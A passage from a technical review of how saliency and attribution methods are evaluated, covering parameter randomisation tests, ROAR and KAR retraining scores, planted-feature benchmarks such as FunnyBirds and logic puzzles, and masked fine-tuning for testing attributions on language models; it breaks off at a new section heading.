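This could help explain a reversal that Binder and colleagues observed. Guided Backprop did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the randomisation test, but much better than all three when the researchers replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches and measured the fall in the class probability. This deletion test may have its own bias towards smooth maps, so the reversal does not prove that Guided Backprop is more faithful. Binder and colleagues conclude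 that similarity after randomisation can show whether a map responds at all, but not which of two responsive methods is better.

### Two revised tests

Smooth MPRT, one of two revisions of the Model Parameter Randomisation Test by Hedström and colleagues, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it with the map from the randomised model. On ImageNet, this made the gradient and SmoothGrad maps look much less responsive to randomisation and hardly affected Guided Backprop. However, the largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the classifier VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for a small part of the gap. Averaging also changes what the test measures, because a person looking at an ordinary gradient map sees the noise.

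Efficient MPRT measures how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

The test sorts the attribution scores into $B$ bins by value, and $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. Suppose a map has eight pixels and four bins, with seven pixels in one bin and the eighth in another. Its complexity $\xi$ is about 0.38. If randomising the model spreads the pixels evenly over the four bins, $\xi$ rises to 1.39 and the test score is about 2.7. A higher test score is better, because a network with random weights should give a less informative map.

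The seeded noise would score about zero, because its values have much the same distribution before and after. In Hedström and colleagues' experiments, random maps did score lower than on the original test, although in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation ranked slightly below them. But the bins do not record where the values lie in the image. If randomisation moved every highlight from a dog to the sky without altering its value, the method would also score zero, even though its map had changed completely.

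The two versions rank methods very differently. Efficient MPRT places Guided Backprop above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original ranking, and no method came first on every task. To decide which version to trust, Hedström and colleagues checked whether each one gave stable results after a minor change to the input or model and different results after a disruptive one. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, one of the revised versions came first in all 16 combinations of task and attribution methods. But the highest score was only 0.74, and many leads were small.

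### Failures caused by the measurement

Researchers have disputed failing verdicts since the first study of parameter randomisation. In that study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that explanations for networks with random weights were similar to those for trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* that for their method the similarity came from ignoring the signs of the attributions and from counting black pixels, which always score zero.

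Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison between the trained and randomised networks' maps on 50 MNIST digits. With the signs kept, the rank correlation fell to zero. With absolute values and black pixels excluded, it levelled off at about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from multiplying by the image, since a bright pixel tends to get a larger score than a grey one whatever the weights are. When they multiplied the images by random numbers, the average correlation between two such products was 0.424. Two unrelated networks would therefore give a correlation of about 0.42 for this method and dataset.

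Heatmaps can also hide a drop in the size of the scores, because the usual display stretches every map to the full range of brightness. The total of the Integrated Gradients scores approached zero as the weights became random, but a viewer of the heatmaps would not see this. Sundararajan and Taly say they have not shown the method to be trustworthy, only that the first study did not show it to be untrustworthy. The later "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reported rank correlations both with and without the signs of the scores.

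A five-pixel map shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose that a method gives these scores before and after randomisation:

$$A = (5, -4, 3, -2, 1), \qquad B = (0.5, 0.4, -0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$$

Three of the signs have changed, and every score is a tenth of its former size. The structural similarity values in the table use all five pixels as one window, with the small constants set to zero.

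| How the researcher compares the maps | Similarity | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, signs kept | 0 | Pass |
| Rank correlation, absolute values | 1 | Fail |
| Structural similarity, absolute values | 0.04 | Pass |
| Structural similarity, absolute values, each map divided by its largest score | 1 | Fail |

Taking absolute values reverses the conclusion drawn from the rank correlation, and rescaling the maps reverses the conclusion drawn from structural similarity. All four figures are correct. The scores changed when the model did, but an unsigned heatmap rescaled to full brightness would look exactly the same before and after.

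Recent studies show milder disagreements of this kind. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), randomising the final layer of an image transformer lowered the rank correlation more steeply than the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores instead of their order. *qZACH-ViT* reports that RISE, which hides random parts of the image, had a cosine similarity close to 1 after randomisation, although its ranking of the patches had deteriorated. The researchers therefore treat RISE's strong performance on deletion-style tests with caution.

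### Taking the image out of the map

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of the similarity comes from multiplying by the image. It compared ordinary Integrated Gradients with a version that uses the averaged gradient without that multiplication. On the image classifier Inception, the structural similarity after randomisation was almost twice as high for the ordinary version. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random once the researchers had randomised the top few layers.

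Leaving out the multiplication has a drawback, because the map then shows each pixel's local effect instead of its contribution. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at both versions of the map to see how much of the visible structure comes from the image.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested the language model BERT on film reviews and concluded that randomisation changes maps more for text than for images. With text, even ordinary Integrated Gradients produced very different maps. BERT represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, and summing the scores along that list lets positive and negative values cancel out, which removes most of the input's influence. But the main comparison used structural similarity for images and cosine similarity for text. They also report rank correlation, which had a median near zero for both. The contrast may therefore be due as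 much to the measure as to the data.

### Images with two objects

A map can also stay the same because the images contain little to highlight besides one object. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should rely on the digit, and an untrained one has nothing else to respond to, so a method could describe both networks correctly and still produce similar maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that ImageNet may have the same problem, because its photographs tend to show a single object in the centre.

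In their terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researcher uses for the test. They propose taking several tasks into account:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

$S(x; M)$ is the attribution map for image $x$ and model $M$. $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained model of the same design. The formula averages the difference between their maps over the tasks $T$ that the image could have come from. The original test used only ordinary tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld designed new ones for which an untrained network should not highlight the right region:

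- They deleted the bottom half of some handwritten digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. Guided Backprop's map of a complete digit then differed clearly from the untrained network's map.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Guided Backprop highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other.
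- They paired small photographs, one from a group of five classes that included "espresso" and the other from a group that included "baboon". The correct label was always the class from the espresso group, and the position varied. They trained a ResNet-18 to about 77 per cent accuracy on these pairs.

In the photograph test, Guided Backprop highlighted both pictures when the network had random weights and when it had been trained only on ordinary images. After the network was trained on the pairs, Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso. The plain gradient did the same. Guided Backprop can therefore respond to what a network has learned, and its failure on ordinary photographs does not prove that it is insensitive to the weights in every case.

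The evidence is example maps, not similarity scores, and two-object images do not always give such a clean result. When Shah and colleagues combined a digit with a meaningless pattern, the gradients of ordinary models highlighted both. The new tasks also do not show whether Guided Backprop can distinguish one class from another. Training did not reward the network for responding to the baboon, so the map could show what the network uses for any class without showing why it chose "espresso" over "banana". The tasks therefore do not refute Nie and colleagues' finding that the map hardly changes with the class.

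Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the test gives no basis for choosing between Guided Backprop and the gradient, not that Guided Backprop is as good. Their revised test is easier to pass because a method needs to respond on only some of the tasks. They accept that this requirement may be too weak to separate existing methods.

### Randomised networks that still resemble the original

Cascading randomisation starts at the top of the network, so some lower layers keep their trained weights until the last stage. Binder and colleagues write the partly randomised network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers, $g$ is the layers above them and $\theta_R$ is the random weights. If the output of $\phi$ doesn't depend on a pixel, the output of the whole network doesn't either, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score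 of zero before and after randomisation.

They tested this on VGG-16 by keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomising the rest. The maps from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation still showed a lake and some grass as unimportant, and the outlines of a fish and a golf ball were still visible.

Strong signals from the trained layers also tend to survive. Suppose that two equally large groups of values enter a randomised neuron and that every value in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the large values together push the neuron's output up, the probability that the small ones push it up by at least as much is

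$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan 10}{\pi} \approx 0.03$$

or less. Regions that strongly activate the trained layers will therefore usually still dominate the output, even though the weights above them are random.

In residual networks, skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The part of the explanation that came through the skip connection hardly changed, which was correct because the randomisation had not changed that part of the computation.

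Hedström and colleagues therefore recommend randomising from the bottom up or comparing only the original and fully randomised models. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested an explanation method in three ways and measured rank correlations at four stages. At the last stage, the correlation was 0.02 from the top down and −0.18 from the bottom up, but 0.92 when the researchers randomised only one layer. The high correlation could mean that the method ignores that layer or that the layer has little effect on the model's output. Measuring how much both the output and the map change would help to distinguish between the two.

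The network's design can also decide the result. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested models that locate objects as well as naming them. They judged maps for 15 images by eye and gave each method a score of up to 7, where a higher score meant a stronger response to randomisation:

| Detector | Guided Backprop, with and without SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad |
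|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

On Faster R-CNN, randomisation produced a checkerboard pattern in the Guided Backprop maps. Structural similarity stayed high because the pattern looked similar, even though its centre had moved. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backprop had nothing to alter in the backward pass and behaved like the plain gradient. Its perfect score on that model is therefore not evidence for the altered backward pass.

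Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. The scoring is rough, but it supports their advice to test each combination of model and method. Their claim that EfficientDet-D0 is the most interpretable of the three detectors goes too far, because a high score mainly shows that the maps changed.

### What a failure still rules out

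Neither Binder and colleagues nor Yona and Greenfeld dispute the basic argument for the test. If a method gives the same map for a trained network and a random one, any conclusion drawn from that map about what the trained network learned would apply equally to the random one, which has learned nothing. A map that highlights a handwritten digit may show exactly what the classifier relies on, but it is no evidence of this if the method produces the same map for an untrained network.

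A failure in this sense applies to the map that people see. The signed scores of Integrated Gradients may respond properly to the weights, but that doesn't help a doctor who sees only an unsigned heatmap that looks the same for both networks. The failure also applies only to the model and data tested. Guided Backprop could not show what the X-ray network had learned about age, but the espresso pairs show that it can be informative elsewhere.

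A failure can also help developers find a specific fault. After SplitLRP did poorly in *Hidden Monotonicity*, the researchers suspected that very large gradients inside their method were masking changes in the randomised layers. Versions of SplitLRP that computed the map closer to the output responded more to those changes, and two related methods that rescale the signal as it passes back through the network responded strongly.

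## Do the two kinds of test agree about the same methods?

ROAR and the randomisation tests give the same verdict on some methods and opposite verdicts on others. In the table, the ROAR verdicts come from the large experiment by Hooker and colleagues, except for Grad-CAM, which they did not test. Most of the randomisation verdicts come from Adebayo and colleagues.

| Method | Randomisation tests | ROAR | Biases that could affect the result |
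|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Worse than random | Noise helps it on randomisation; ragged masks hurt it on ROAR |
| Integrated Gradients | Split: the signs change, the visible outline stays | Worse than random | Multiplication by the image; negative pixels left in place |
| Guided Backprop | Fails | Worse than random | Images with a single object make randomisation harder to pass |
| Grad-CAM | Passes, though structural similarity stays high | Among the best in smaller experiments | Coarse maps help it on ROAR and hurt it on randomisation |
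| SmoothGrad of the gradient | Passes the label test | Worse than random | Negative pixels left in place |
| VarGrad | Probably depends on the underlying method | Far better than random | Compact masks help it on ROAR |

Both kinds of test give fairly clear results for Gradient, Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. The results agree for Guided Backprop, which does badly on both, and Grad-CAM, which does well on both, but they conflict for Gradient and SmoothGrad.

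An attribution map can depend on the model's weights and still rank the pixels badly, so the two tests can disagree without either being wrong.

### Where the verdicts differ

The biases in the table could explain much of the plain gradient's mismatch. But ranking by magnitude, which corrects for the sign, raises its ROAR result only slightly above random.

Khakzar and colleagues, in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, made a gradient do well on both tests by pruning the network separately for each image. They switched off the neurons that contributed least to the class score and took the gradient of the remaining network. On ResNet-50, switching off about 70 per cent of the neurons changed the output by 15 per cent on average. Compared with the ordinary gradient, the pruned gradient did much better on ROAR and responded about as strongly to randomisation.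 Neurons that hardly affect the decision may therefore cause much of the ordinary gradient's poor ranking. However, the pruned map explains a slightly different network, and pruning 95 per cent of the neurons made the ROAR result worse again.

SmoothGrad worsened the gradient's ROAR score, which is harder to explain. It averages over noisy copies of the input, which makes the map smoother and should help on ROAR. The averaging may cancel random fluctuations and leave pixels with consistently negative attributions at the bottom of the ranking, where ROAR removes them last. Ranking the averaged map by absolute value would show how much of the poor score comes from the sign of the attributions.

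Integrated Gradients passes one kind of test and fails the other, and which one it passes depends on whether the signs of its attributions are kept. With signs, the rank correlation between its maps before and after randomisation falls to zero, which is a pass, but the method does worse than random deletion on ROAR. Without signs, its maps stay similar after randomisation, which is a failure, but it does slightly better than random deletion on ROAR. Researchers who keep the signs in one test and drop them in the other could therefore report two passes or two failures for the same method.

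Grad-CAM's good results on both tests are more convincing because its coarse maps affect those results in opposite ways. Coarseness probably helps on ROAR, since Yang Zhang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, smoothed the maps of their own more detailed method and its ROAR result became similar to Grad-CAM's. It is a handicap on randomisation, because Khakzar and colleagues found that enlarging a small grid makes the maps from before and after randomisation look more alike. Coarseness alone therefore cannot explain why Grad-CAM does well on both, but it is still unclear how much of its ROAR lead would remain if every method had equally smooth masks.

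The two kinds of test disagree most about VarGrad built on Guided Backprop, which has the best ROAR score on Birdsnap. Guided Backprop returns nearly the same map for a trained and a random network. If the maps were identical for every noisy copy of an image, their variance over those copies would be identical too, and VarGrad would also fail the randomisation test. Because the maps differ slightly, VarGrad could in principle amplify the differences.

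ROAR tends to give compact masks better scores, which could explain the good score here, since a random rectangle does about as well on a similar bird dataset. Researchers could check this by computing these VarGrad maps from a network with random weights and running ROAR on them. If accuracy still fell to about 5 per cent, the good score would not depend on anything the network had learned. Compactness does not obviously explain why Guided Backprop is the best starting point for VarGrad on Birdsnap while the gradient is best on ImageNet and Food-101.

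### Rectified Gradient

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) supported a new method, Rectified Gradient, with both pictures and retraining scores. The method is a stricter form of Guided Backprop. On the backward pass, it multiplies the signal at each ReLU by the ReLU's activation and lets the signal through only if the product exceeds a threshold. In the main comparison, the threshold was the 98th percentile of the products in each layer. Finally, the method multiplies the result by the image and sets negative values to zero. With a threshold of zero, it is the same as Guided Backprop multiplied by the image, with negative values set to zero.

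The maps looked very good on ImageNet photographs, highlighting the object with almost no noise in the background. Kim and colleagues also altered images imperceptibly so that the network predicted a different class, and many of the maps changed a great deal. They took this as evidence that their method responds to the class, unlike Guided Backprop, which merely recovers the image. But a large change could also be a sign of instability, which Ghorbani and colleagues had found in other methods even when the predicted label stayed the same.

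The retraining experiment used CIFAR-10, with three training runs for each method and fraction. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for ROAR and the area above it for KAR, so lower is better in both columns:

| Ranking | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Rectified Gradient | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
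| Guided Backprop | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |

Rectified Gradient comes first in both columns, but its lead over random is about 0.106 on KAR and only 0.018 on ROAR. On ROAR it beats gradient times input by 0.0023. The evidence that it finds important pixels therefore comes mainly from KAR.

The ROAR scores may be so close together because of how the maps were prepared. To make the rival maps as sparse as their own, Kim and colleagues set low scores to zero, and in the visual comparison they kept only the top 5 per cent. If they used the same cut-off for ROAR, most pixels were tied at zero, and when ROAR removed 30 per cent of the pixels, the attribution method had chosen only a small part of them.

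Later tests of Rectified Gradient were less favourable. Khakzar and colleagues found that its attributions, like Guided Backprop's, hardly changed when they randomised the weights of a ResNet-50. It also did about as badly as Guided Backprop on ROAR, on both CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap. Objects were still recognisable after the top-ranked half of the pixels was removed, because the method had mostly marked edges.

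Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, found a more basic fault in Rectified Gradient, which cannot highlight black pixels. They took 4,000 photographs, put a black square on a random half, and trained a small network to detect the square. The network was right 99.8 per cent of the time, so it must have relied on the square, but Rectified Gradient gave every pixel inside it a score of zero. This happens because the method's last step multiplies by the image, in which black has the value 0. When they left out this step, the map highlighted the square. Rescaling the pixel values to run from −0.5 to 0.5 only means that middle grey pixels score zero instead, and the method then missed parts of great grey owls.

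Both kinds of test could detect this fault, which was not apparent from the attractive pictures. The black square scores zero whatever the weights are, so that part of the map cannot change when they are randomised. In ROAR, the square would stay in the image until nearly everything else had been removed, and a retrained model could still find it.

### How far the CIFAR-10 experiments agree

Three papers that propose new attribution methods report ROAR results on CIFAR-10:

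| Method | Kim and colleagues, 2019 | Khakzar and colleagues, 2019 | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Level with random | Poor | No result |
| Integrated Gradients | Slightly better than random | Poor | Poor |
| Guided Backprop | Slightly better than random | Poor | Poor |
| Grad-CAM | No result | Among the best | Among the best |
| Rectified Gradient | Best | Poor | No result |

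The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did poorly on this benchmark in all the experiments, and Grad-CAM did well in the two that included it. Rectified Gradient came first in the paper that introduced it but near the bottom in a paper proposing a rival method. The two papers used different networks and prepared the maps differently, so the disagreement does not prove either result wrong. In all three papers, the researchers' own method was among the best, which is a reason to give more weight to their results for other people's methods.

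### Planting the answer

Brocki and Chung could judge the map because they knew what the network had to use. Other researchers have also designed tasks so that this is known, and the results can help to judge ROAR and the randomisation tests as well as the attribution methods.

Kim and colleagues replaced a corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10 by 10 pixel patch of random colours. Because the patch was useless for telling the classes apart, they expected it to be blank in a good attribution map. DeepLIFT and Rectified Gradient came close to this, but the gradient and several other methods gave the patch substantial scores.

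It is debatable whether the gradient was wrong. Suppose a network computes $2x_1 + 0.7x_3$ and $x_3$ was 1 in every training image. Training need not remove the weight of 0.7, because a constant input acts like a bias. A gradient of 0.7 correctly describes how the output would change if $x_3$ changed, even though $x_3$ does not help separate the classes.

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) describes a dataset of objects pasted into photographs of scenes. One classifier was trained to identify the object and another to identify the scene. The object classifier was right 91.1 per cent of the time on the combined pictures but 9.7 per cent on scenes without objects, about what guessing would achieve. An attribution method should therefore give the object more importance for the object classifier than for the scene classifier.

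*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) deliberately introduces bugs, including a background that gives away the class, incorrect labels in the training data, and a coding error that resets the weights to random values. The reset is a practical version of the parameter randomisation test. A method that passes that test might help a developer notice such an error, but could still fail to reveal a misleading background.

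Redundancy can undermine these tests too. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, examined the dataset behind the background bug, in which the background perfectly separated dogs from birds. The original study had assumed that a correct map should highlight only the background. But a model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same data was accurate when shown the animal alone, the background alone or both together. The model in the original study may therefore not have relied only on the background.

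### Making the planted feature necessary

Zhou and colleagues solved this problem by changing the labels. They started with photographs of two similar bird species and gave each photograph a new positive or negative label at random, with equal chances. They then altered every image with the positive label by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. The species no longer predicted the label, so a model could beat 50 per cent accuracy only by using the alteration. With 200 test images, a model that ignored the alteration would have less than one chance in $10^{40}$ of reaching 95 per cent.

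The correct map should highlight the altered region even in the unaltered images, because there the absence of a watermark is the evidence for the negative label. The score is the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls inside the region $F$:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Seventy of the 100 models exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these models, an attribution method should have placed close to 100 per cent of its attribution in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image, but none of the five methods did so consistently. The best, SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, placed an average of 69 per cent there, compared with the 40 per cent expected from a random map. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent.

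The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM were among the five, so methods that do well on randomisation can still fail to find the one feature a model uses. Zhou and colleagues also followed the maps during training. As accuracy rose, each model must have relied more on the alteration, so the alteration's share of the attribution should have risen too. Only SHAP with the watermark showed a consistent rise, and the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations. This test checks whether a map changes in the right direction as the weights change, whereas a randomisation test checks only whether it changes.

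In a further 120 models, the new labels matched the originals between 50 and 100 per cent of the time. Suppose the match is 60 per cent. A perfect model needs the alteration to get from 60 to 100 per cent accuracy, while the bird alone can take it from 50 to at most 60. The Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the two:

$$v(\text{alteration}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.6)\big] = 0.45, \qquad v(\text{bird}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.6 - 0.5) + 0\big] = 0.05$$

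The alteration should therefore get at least 90 per cent of the credit. As the labels became more predictable from the bird, SHAP's scores fell as expected for the watermark but not for the other alterations, even though SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values.

These datasets would remove one weakness of ROAR, because a retrained model would have no second copy of the information to use. Mask leakage could still be severe. If a method highlights the watermark in images that have one and a bird's head in the rest, the position of the removed pixels reveals the label, and ROAR would give its worst score to a method that was right for half the images.

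### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed cleanly. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that the remaining parts could belong to. The model being explained has already seen such birds in training, so the test does not need a second, retrained model.

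One part of the test resembles the single-patch deletion score that the same researchers developed later, but it removes body parts instead of patches. Another part is a behavioural consistency test with a known answer. The researchers ask for explanations of two wrong species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. When the species changes, the highlights should move to the pair that species shares with the bird. Guided Backprop was not tested, but it would probably do badly because its map hardly changes with the class.

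Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and explanation method. Among methods that work on any model, Integrated Gradients had the best average score. Grad-CAM tended to miss relevant parts, perhaps because its maps are coarse and the parts are small. In the CIFAR-10 ROAR results, by contrast, Grad-CAM did well and Integrated Gradients did badly. Taking absolute values slightly lowered the overall score of Integrated Gradients, whereas squaring the attribution scores helps on ROAR.

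Adding up the scores within each part of the image could explain the reversal, because a map can rank the parts correctly and still be a poor guide to individual pixels. Suppose four beak pixels score 9, −6, 5 and −4, and four background pixels score 2, 1, −1 and −1. The totals are 4 and 1, so the beak correctly ranks first. If ROAR deletes the four highest-scoring pixels, it removes 9, 5, 2 and 1, which leaves half the beak in the image.

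The planted answer in *FunnyBirds* has the same limitation as the single-patch test, because removing one part at a time treats the parts as independent. BagNet, whose design fits this assumption, again did well, with the highest overall score. All the methods were weak at ranking the parts by importance. Hesse and colleagues point out that attribution maps may be too crude a summary of the model.

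### Logical puzzles

Logical puzzles offer more control because researchers can list every valid way to reach the answer. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) extended their earlier puzzles to 21 datasets and 14 attribution methods, and trained 404,880 networks. An attribution method should score every input needed for the answer higher than every irrelevant input.

For example, suppose an AND gate has two true inputs, and a third, irrelevant input scores 1. Both gate inputs are necessary, so both must score above 1. Scores of 3 and 2 pass, while 3 and 0.5 fail. If both gate inputs are false, either one settles the output, so only one has to score above 1. This rule avoids penalising a map for leaving out a redundant copy, which ROAR can do.

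About 75 per cent of the original networks solved their puzzle perfectly, and the main results use only these. No attribution method captured all the necessary information in every kind of puzzle. As in the earlier puzzles, the masks gave the retrained models information about the class, so retraining scores can mislead even on data this simple.

The best treatment of the sign also varied by method. Schwenke and Atzmueller tried leaving the scores unchanged, setting negative values to zero, and taking absolute values. Integrated Gradients did best with absolute values, DeepLIFT with negative values set to zero, and Grad-CAM with unchanged scores. A benchmark that applies one rule to all methods could therefore favour some of them. However, the researchers chose each method's treatment by its results on one of their own measures, so the same treatments may not be best for photographs.

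Artificial data may leave out difficulties that matter in practice. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests methods against a known answer in fully synthetic settings, acknowledges that these settings may look primitive next to real datasets and presents them as a laboratory check to run before using a method on real data. Because the settings are so simple, a method's failure there is a clear warning, but its success is weaker evidence about how it would perform on a large network.

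### Do the measures agree with each other?

In the CIFAR-10 scores from Kim and colleagues, the rank correlation between ROAR and KAR is about 0.79 across seven attribution methods, compared with about −0.90 across the twelve methods on Birdsnap. One likely reason for the difference is that Kim and colleagues set low attribution scores to zero in every map, so the methods no longer differed in how they treated negative evidence. Their ROAR scores are very close together, though, so a little random variation in training could change the CIFAR-10 correlation.

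In one study, Zhang and colleagues found that Grad-CAM ranked above Integrated Gradients under ROAR on CIFAR-10. It also ranked higher on ImageNet, both when they masked random sets of pixels and when they inserted or deleted pixels in order of importance. However, all of these tests blank out pixels, so they may agree partly because they share a bias.

The methods ranked differently on a measure of how much of the attribution falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object. Guided Backprop scored highest at 0.421, ahead of Grad-CAM at 0.283 and Integrated Gradients at 0.155, although it did much worse than Grad-CAM on ROAR and fails the randomisation test. Grad-CAM's coarse maps spill over the edge of the box, which lowers its score whether or not they are faithful.

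Results for SmoothGrad-Squared of Integrated Gradients also depend on the test. It did well on ROAR but badly on the single-patch deletion test. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) used its own faithfulness tests and found it the most promising method for exposing a false clue planted in the training data.

Some of these disagreements may come from the networks instead of the tests. In *FunnyBirds*, the ranking of the methods changed from one network to another even though the birds and the scoring stayed the same. Hesse and colleagues also found that the methods that work on any model scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. The table of six methods has to compare ROAR results for ResNet-50 with randomisation results for Inception v3, so it mixes differences between the tests with differences between the networks. Running both tests on the same maps from the same network would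 separate the two kinds of difference.

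## Can these tests be used on language models?

Researchers have run ROAR on small text classifiers, including the recursive version that recomputes the scores after each round of retraining. ROAR is harder to run on large language models. An outside evaluator usually can't retrain the model, because they can only send it text and read its reply. Retraining would be expensive even for the developer. A minimal ROAR study, with one attribution method, a random control, five fractions and five repeats, takes 50 training runs, and each would train the model from scratch. The study would also need many more attribution maps than one on a classifier, because a generative model makes a separate prediction at every token of its training text.

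Fine-tuning an existing model is cheaper than training from scratch, but the runs still add up. Song and colleagues needed 405 retrained models just for their unblurred maps on three small image datasets. A text study with 16 datasets, nine attribution methods, a random control, nine fractions from 10 to 90 per cent and five repeats would need

$$16 \times 10 \times 9 \times 5 = 7{,}200 \text{ fine-tuning runs}$$

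Deleting words also causes problems that deleting pixels does not. Removing "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, and removing "film" leaves an ungrammatical one. Replacing the word with a blank marker preserves the positions of the other words, but a model that has rarely seen the marker may react to it unpredictably.

Finally, ROAR measures accuracy, which is simple when the output is one label. A language model may phrase the same correct answer in many ways. Scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the overlap with a reference text, could replace accuracy, but they would penalise a good answer phrased differently from the reference.

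### Training a model to accept gaps

The nearest substitute for ROAR on text trains the model to handle missing words before anyone deploys it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa, which learned language by filling in masked words. Its original training masked only a small share of each text, and ordinary fine-tuning tends to make such a model forget what the mask means. They therefore changed the fine-tuning:

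1. Leave half of the texts in each training batch intact, so that normal performance doesn't suffer.
2. For each of the other texts, draw a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and mask that share of the tokens at random.
3. After training, mask the test texts in order of importance, recomputing the scores after each step, and compare the fall in accuracy with that for random masking.

The third step is the recursive version of ROAR without retraining. The random training masks prevent mask leakage, as they do in F-Fidelity. The estimate falls from 7,200 runs to 80, one for each repeat on each dataset.

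Masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on intact texts, but it took up to about twice as many passes through the data. On two sets of artificial stories, the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to converge, in three of five runs at worst. When every token was masked, models with masked fine-tuning did as well as always guessing the most common class, the best that can be expected when the text is hidden. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse. Madsen and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. With masked fine-tuning, the two were consistently similar, except on a few datasets at 100 per cent masking.

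The table uses the same score as the Recursive ROAR study. A score of 0 is no better than random masking, and 100 means accuracy immediately falls to the fully masked level. SST2 consists of sentences from film reviews, and bAbI-2 consists of questions about short artificial stories.

| Method | SST2, masked fine-tuning | SST2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR |
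|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, unsigned | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Gradient times input, unsigned | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2 | – | 65.7 | – |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 105.6 | – | 136.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 54.9 | – | 96.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |
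| Beam search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

Signed methods can score above 100 because masking the words they select can push the model towards the wrong answer. In "The plot is dull but the acting is superb", masking "superb" leaves only the evidence for a negative review, so accuracy can fall below its level on a blank text.

Leave-one-out, the text version of Occlusion, does well on this test partly because both work by masking. Beam search searches directly for the masking order that scores best on the test, so ranking first is not independent evidence that it is faithful. Scores are also higher than under Recursive ROAR, but the difference is hard to interpret because a retrained model can compensate for missing words.

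F-Fidelity fine-tunes a model only for the test, whereas here the fine-tuned model is the one in use, so the test and the explanation concern the same model. The developer has to adopt this training in advance, so the test cannot be used on explanations of a model already fine-tuned in the ordinary way. It also does not yet extend to models that generate text.

### Asking the model to explain itself

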